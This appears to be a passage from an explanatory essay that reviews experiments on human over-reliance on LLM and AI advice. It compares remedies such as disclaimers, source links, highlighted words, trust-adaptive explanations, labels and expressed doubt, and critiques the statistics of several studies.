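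Whether people reject or accept too much seems to depend on how the system's ability compares with their own, or with what they believe their own to be. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice about skin images and heavily on their own judgement. Classifying skin images is a dermatologist's speciality, whereas most of the nurses in the vignette study were judging diagnoses that they wouldn't normally make alone. Unlike the dermatologists, many of the nurses may not have had a strong first opinion to defend.

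People are more likely to reject an AI after seeing it make errors, as happened with people watching self-driving cars. In the 2022 headline experiment, learning that a text came from an AI didn't make people more likely to reject it.

When a user and a system disagree, the user should switch to the system's answer if it is more likely to be right than her own. The physicians' LLM was right in 78% of the disagreements where one side was right, so the physicians had good reason to defer to it more often. Ren's students had no such reason, because GPT-5.4's recommendations were right 66.3% of the time and students working alone were right 65.8% of the time. Students who used it did better than either alone, at 72.4%, even though they accepted most of its wrong recommendations.

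### Misjudging one's own contribution

Even people who judge an output correctly can misjudge how much of it they owe to the AI. For example, a student might submit a proof from an LLM, know that it is correct, and wrongly conclude that she could have written it herself.

Ren asked students after each problem how much the AI had influenced them, and concluded that those using ChatGPT underestimated its influence. The measurements can't support this, because the study rescaled both reported influence and actual agreement with the LLM to average zero across this group and a second group that also did a reflection exercise. These scales can show that one group underestimated the influence more than the other, but not that students underestimated it on average. The scores reported for the two groups, −0.22 and −0.02, also can't both be right, because the groups were the same size and their scores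 should add up to zero.

The paper also reports that 59% of these students' final answers matched the LLM's recommendation, but its figures for accuracy and wrong advice imply that at least about 80% did. Agreement is a poor measure of influence anyway, since a student who had already chosen the same answer would match the LLM without being influenced by it. A safer finding is that students' reports of influence were only weakly related to how often they agreed with the LLM (a correlation of 0.24).

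The students' greater confidence with the LLM was mostly justified. Their average confidence in final answers was 7.7 points higher with the LLM than without it (76.1 versus 68.4 out of 100), and their accuracy was 6.6 points higher. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 3.7 points with the LLM and 2.6 points without it, so the LLM added little overconfidence on average.

Students also tended to credit their own ability and effort when they were right and to blame the AI or the difficulty of the problem when they were wrong. The effect averaged 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Ren treats this as a self-serving bias, and some of it probably is. But a student who followed a wrong recommendation has good reason to call the AI a cause of the error, so the ratings can't separate excuses from accurate explanations.

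In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) name the more general mistake of treating work done with an LLM as evidence of what one can do without it. They expect it when the LLM does something that normally requires expertise, when the user can't easily separate the LLM's contribution from her own, and when the result reads like skilled work. For example, a man who writes excellent Spanish letters with an LLM may start calling himself fluent in Spanish.

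This differs from over-reliance because it can happen even when the output is correct. The letters may be perfect, and the man may have had a Spanish colleague check every one. It resembles the illusion of validity because the fluent, coherent text makes him confident about how well he would write without help, which the text predicts poorly. Kim and colleagues define the mistake and give examples but report no experiment, so how common it is remains unknown.

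Working with an AI can also change what people do later without it. In a second experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified images with the biased AI made the same kind of error as the AI after its labels disappeared. The experiment doesn't show what these people believed about their own skill.

A direct test of the LLM fallacy would have people complete tasks with or without an LLM, predict how well they would do on similar tasks alone, and then do those tasks alone. If people who had used the LLM overestimated their unaided scores by more than the others did, they would be mistaking its skill for their own.

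## What helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones

Some remedies give people evidence about a particular answer, such as a source, a visible contradiction or an expression of doubt that appears mainly when the answer is wrong. Others lower people's trust in everything an LLM produces. A notice that "AI can make mistakes", for example, is the same for every answer, so it gives people no reason to reject one and accept another.

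### How a warning can add mistakes

Suppose an LLM gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose a general warning then makes her reject a random third of the answers she would have accepted. Now suppose instead that the LLM provides links that expose a third of the wrong answers she would have accepted, without making her reject any right ones.

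| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 720 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 200 |
| General warning | 480 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 400 |
| Links | 720 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 160 |

Both remedies reduce over-reliance from 60% to 40%, but the warning doubles the total number of mistakes, while the links reduce it by a fifth. An experimenter who recorded only the wrong answers people accepted couldn't tell the two remedies apart. With these numbers, the warning would reduce mistakes only if fewer than 40% of the LLM's answers were right.

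A real warning may work better than this, because people can respond by checking the answers or by first rejecting those that seem least plausible.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies and measured both kinds of mistake with each. They analysed answers from 397 people recruited online, who worked on two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw deliberately good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

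One group saw the plain advice. Another also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red highlighting on words to which the LLM had assigned a low probability. The last saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

The table shows how often people switched to the LLM's answer on the logic questions when their own first answer was different.

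| Version | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice. People also seemed to follow good advice less often, although this could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues conclude that the remedies generally reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. But the gap between how often people followed good and bad advice was wider with all three remedies than with plain advice, so the study may have been too small to detect real improvements.

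The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad (from 1.17 to 1.62, p = 0.04). This is surprising because its wording was the same under every answer. Perhaps it prompted people to return to the question, where they could check the argument. The result is fragile, though, because the paper reports 36 such comparisons, and one or two would probably reach p = 0.04 by chance.

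On the jars, where people could check little from a photograph, no remedy significantly improved the ratio. Withholding the answer reduced the use of good advice from 91% to 67% and of bad advice from 85% to 57%, counting any movement towards the LLM's estimate as use. People had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and some apparently decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

The disclaimer added hardly any time. Withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time spent on their own first estimate. People also found the advice less helpful under each of the three remedies.

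Each person saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer. But they cite one study in a real classroom where a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on an LLM's wrong guidance.

### Sources

Asking an LLM more questions seems to be a poor substitute for outside evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. In 47 repeat attempts, people changed their answer only three times, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8. Across both attempts, people answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

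The researchers then tested sources and explanations in an online experiment with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared response from a fictional LLM, which was right half the time. The response gave an answer alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

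| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The wrong answers to these questions usually sounded more plausible. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

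Explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, but even with sources, people did barely better than chance.

Sources helped less when the answer came with an explanation, as most LLM answers do. In those cases, adding sources raised the share of correct judgements by 3.8 percentage points but took people about 18 seconds longer per question on average, or about eight extra minutes for each mistake avoided.

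Sources would probably have helped more if more people had opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the clicks may not have caused the whole difference. Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

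Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, whether the LLM was right or wrong. Some participants wrote that just having links made an answer more credible. This is dangerous when the links don't support the answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians readily gave up right answers when a citation only seemed to support the LLM.

### Visible contradictions

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

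As the illusion of validity predicts, people trusted the coherent explanations more than the contradictory ones, although both supported wrong answers. However, the contradictions occurred naturally in three particular questions, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. The effect was also limited, since even when an explanation contradicted its answer, people accepted the answer more than two-thirds of the time.

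Pointing out contradictions, as Kim and colleagues suggest, could therefore help readers who would otherwise miss them. It can't help with the other nine explanations, which were wrong but contained no contradictions.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about its advice, for example by making them decide first or wait before they can accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance on an AI significantly more than showing explanations did. But there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. The designs were also most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought, who may need less help than others.

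Later experiments show that deciding before seeing the advice is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' study answered first, and those who saw plain advice still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had also answered first. Neither study had a group that skipped this step, so over-reliance might have been even higher without it.

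A milder approach is to pose an explanation as a question. An assistant could give the populations of Brazil and South America and ask what share of the continent's people live in Brazil, instead of stating that it is more than two-thirds. A reader who does the division will find the mistake. The speed-limit question in the driving experiments works similarly.

Bo and colleagues' study also left the last step to the reader, by withholding answers, and it shows the main risk, which is that people may ignore good advice along with bad when that step takes effort. A question can also mislead if its premises are wrong. If the assistant has the populations wrong, the reader will do the division correctly but reach a false conclusion, and she will be more confident in it because she worked it out herself.

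### Adjusting help to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, propose giving people different help depending on how much they trust the system at that moment. Participants solved 30 problems in a row, either school science questions or, for doctors recruited online, medical diagnoses. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments, the AI was simulated and was right 64% or 71% of the time.

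When the AI disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis, the doctor's trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% for doctors with lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% for doctors with higher trust.

The researchers therefore showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced wrongful rejections by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the opposing reasons reduced wrongful acceptances by 10% to 23%. Showing the same kinds of text all the time generally worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse.

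They also tested this with a real but small LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group:

| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These results are promising but probably overstate how well the method works. The table covers only the problems where trust was low or high and the LLM disagreed with the person's first answer. The help people received could change their trust, so the two groups may have differed in which people had low or high trust. In the experiments with supporting explanations, people also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

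A separate experiment supports part of that suspicion. Making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before deciding on a science question reduced over-reliance without any explanation. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds did not help.

The method would be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot because people would have to keep reporting their trust and would seldom learn at once whether an answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. A user who rates her trust in a nearly perfect system at 9 out of 10 may also be right, and giving her reasons to doubt the system could make her decisions worse.

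### Prompts when someone relies too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, inferred trust from what people did instead of asking them about it. Participants used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each point they could use the drone's automatic inspection or check the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, while people were right more than 80% of the time in both.

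If someone repeatedly chose the automatic inspection in bad weather, the system classified this as over-trust and gave a cue. One group saw the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." Other groups saw a warning triangle, heard a falling tone or saw a cartoon drone. A control group received no cue, though everyone could see an indicator of the drone's reliability throughout.

| In bad weather | No cue | Written cue |
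|---|---|---|
| Inspections people did themselves | 22% | 63% |
| Sensitivity to potholes (d′; 0 is chance) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Correct inspections | 60% | 72% |

The constant indicator barely changed the control group's behavior, while the written cue nearly tripled the number of inspections people did themselves. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not. The other three cues had smaller effects, perhaps because people can't tell from a triangle or a tone what to reconsider.

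The gain in accuracy is about what you would expect from the change in behaviour. If people are right 86% of the time and the drone 50%, doing 63% of the inspections by hand gives an overall accuracy of 73%. The researchers expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10, so each extra manual inspection would have added only 5 seconds.

However, the experiment tested the cue under favorable conditions. The researchers controlled the weather and knew when people were more accurate than the drone, whereas an LLM developer would have to estimate both the LLM's accuracy and the user's for each kind of question. The cue never appeared when the drone was the better choice, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have followed the cue when it was wrong. The result is also based on only 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 steered the drone off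 course and didn't finish in time.

### Labelling answers as false

A developer or fact-checker who knows that an answer is false can label it as false. Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, showed 546 people in China the same exchange with an AI about the approval of an encryption standard. Half read that the answer contained fabricated information, and the other half read that experts had verified it.

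People rated the seriousness of the answer's errors at 6.26 out of 7 with the first label and 2.07 with the second. Their trust in generative AI averaged 4.43 with the first label and 5.50 with the second. Since the text was identical, the labels caused these differences. A wrong label might have been just as convincing, as the wrong "true" and "false" labels were in the headline experiment.

The trust questions were about generative AI in general, such as whether it can understand the questions people raise in their work. A label on one answer may therefore have affected trust in all answers, and so acted partly like a general warning. Every group saw a label, so it is unclear how much the warning lowered trust and how much the assurance raised it. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether people accepted or rejected later answers, so the experiment can't show whether the labels improved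 anyone's judgement.

Labels take readers almost no time to read, but someone has to find the false answers first. If a developer could find them reliably, correcting or withholding those answers would usually be better than labeling them.

### Training LLMs to express doubt

Developers can instead train an LLM to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the LLM in the first example writes "I'm not sure" before 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The phrase then appears before 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so an answer with it has a 40% chance of being right and an answer without it has a 90% chance. If the LLM instead wrote the phrase before 30% of all its answers, right or wrong, an answer would have an 80% chance of being right with or without it, and the phrase would not help readers tell which answers were wrong.

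Steyvers and colleagues' estimates suggest that readers use the doubt an LLM expresses when it matches the LLM's confidence. Expressed doubt may also lead people to check the answer. In a pilot with only six participants, Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*) found that people opened the source 70% of the time when an answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't.

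To train a model to express doubt accurately, developers need to reward "I don't know" more than a wrong guess. Most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give zero for both. Developers also need to measure uncertainty about facts separately from uncertainty about wording. An LLM may assign a low probability to a word merely because several synonyms would fit, which may be one reason the highlighting in Bo and colleagues' study helped so little.

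In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write that LLMs cannot reliably express uncertainty and tend to sound confident by default. Newer models may still have this problem, since a leading model in 2026 badly overestimated its chances of success on research-level mathematics.

### Testing for over-reliance before release

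Ibrahim and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that measuring over-reliance should be central to how developers study and deploy LLMs. They review three common measures:

- **Acceptance:** how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. This counts people who would have given the same answer anyway.
- **Switching:** how often people drop their own first answer for the AI's.
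- **Weight of advice:** how far people move towards the AI's estimate, or (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate). Someone who guesses 400 beans, sees an estimate of 600 and settles on 550 gives the advice a weight of 0.75.

These measures suit advice that is a single label or number. Most LLM output is harder to score, because an essay can be partly right and advice about a relationship may have no agreed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few studies of reliance on LLMs have mostly asked people to judge whether statements are true or false.

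A useful test before release would show people both right and wrong outputs from the new model and record how many of each they accept. If developers reported only how many wrong outputs people accept, they could improve the result by attaching a warning to every output, even if it also made people reject right ones. If 2% of outputs are wrong, testers need about 5,000 outputs to get 100 wrong ones. They could include a higher share of errors than normal, but people may then be more suspicious than they would be of the real product.

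### Whether more accurate models solve the problem

People can accept fewer errors from a more accurate model without getting better at spotting them, as in the example of the nurse and the medication summaries. If people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, as participants did when Kim and colleagues showed them explanations and sources, they would accept about 385 wrong answers per 1,000 from a system that is right half the time, and about 15 from one that is right 98% of the time. For many everyday uses, that improvement matters more than any warning or link.

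There is no comparable evidence that people have become better at spotting the errors that remain. Some useful clues may disappear as models improve. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings made arguments for wrong answers more consistent. No one appears to have repeated these experiments with the leading models of 2026, so better sources and more honest expressions of doubt may now help people more than they did.

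Greater accuracy also changes which remedies are worth using. If the LLM in the first example were right 98% of the time, the general warning would make the user reject another 294 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones. Links would still help, but spending 20 seconds on them for every answer would take her about 83 minutes for each error she avoided. That may be reasonable for drug doses, but few people would do it for film trivia.
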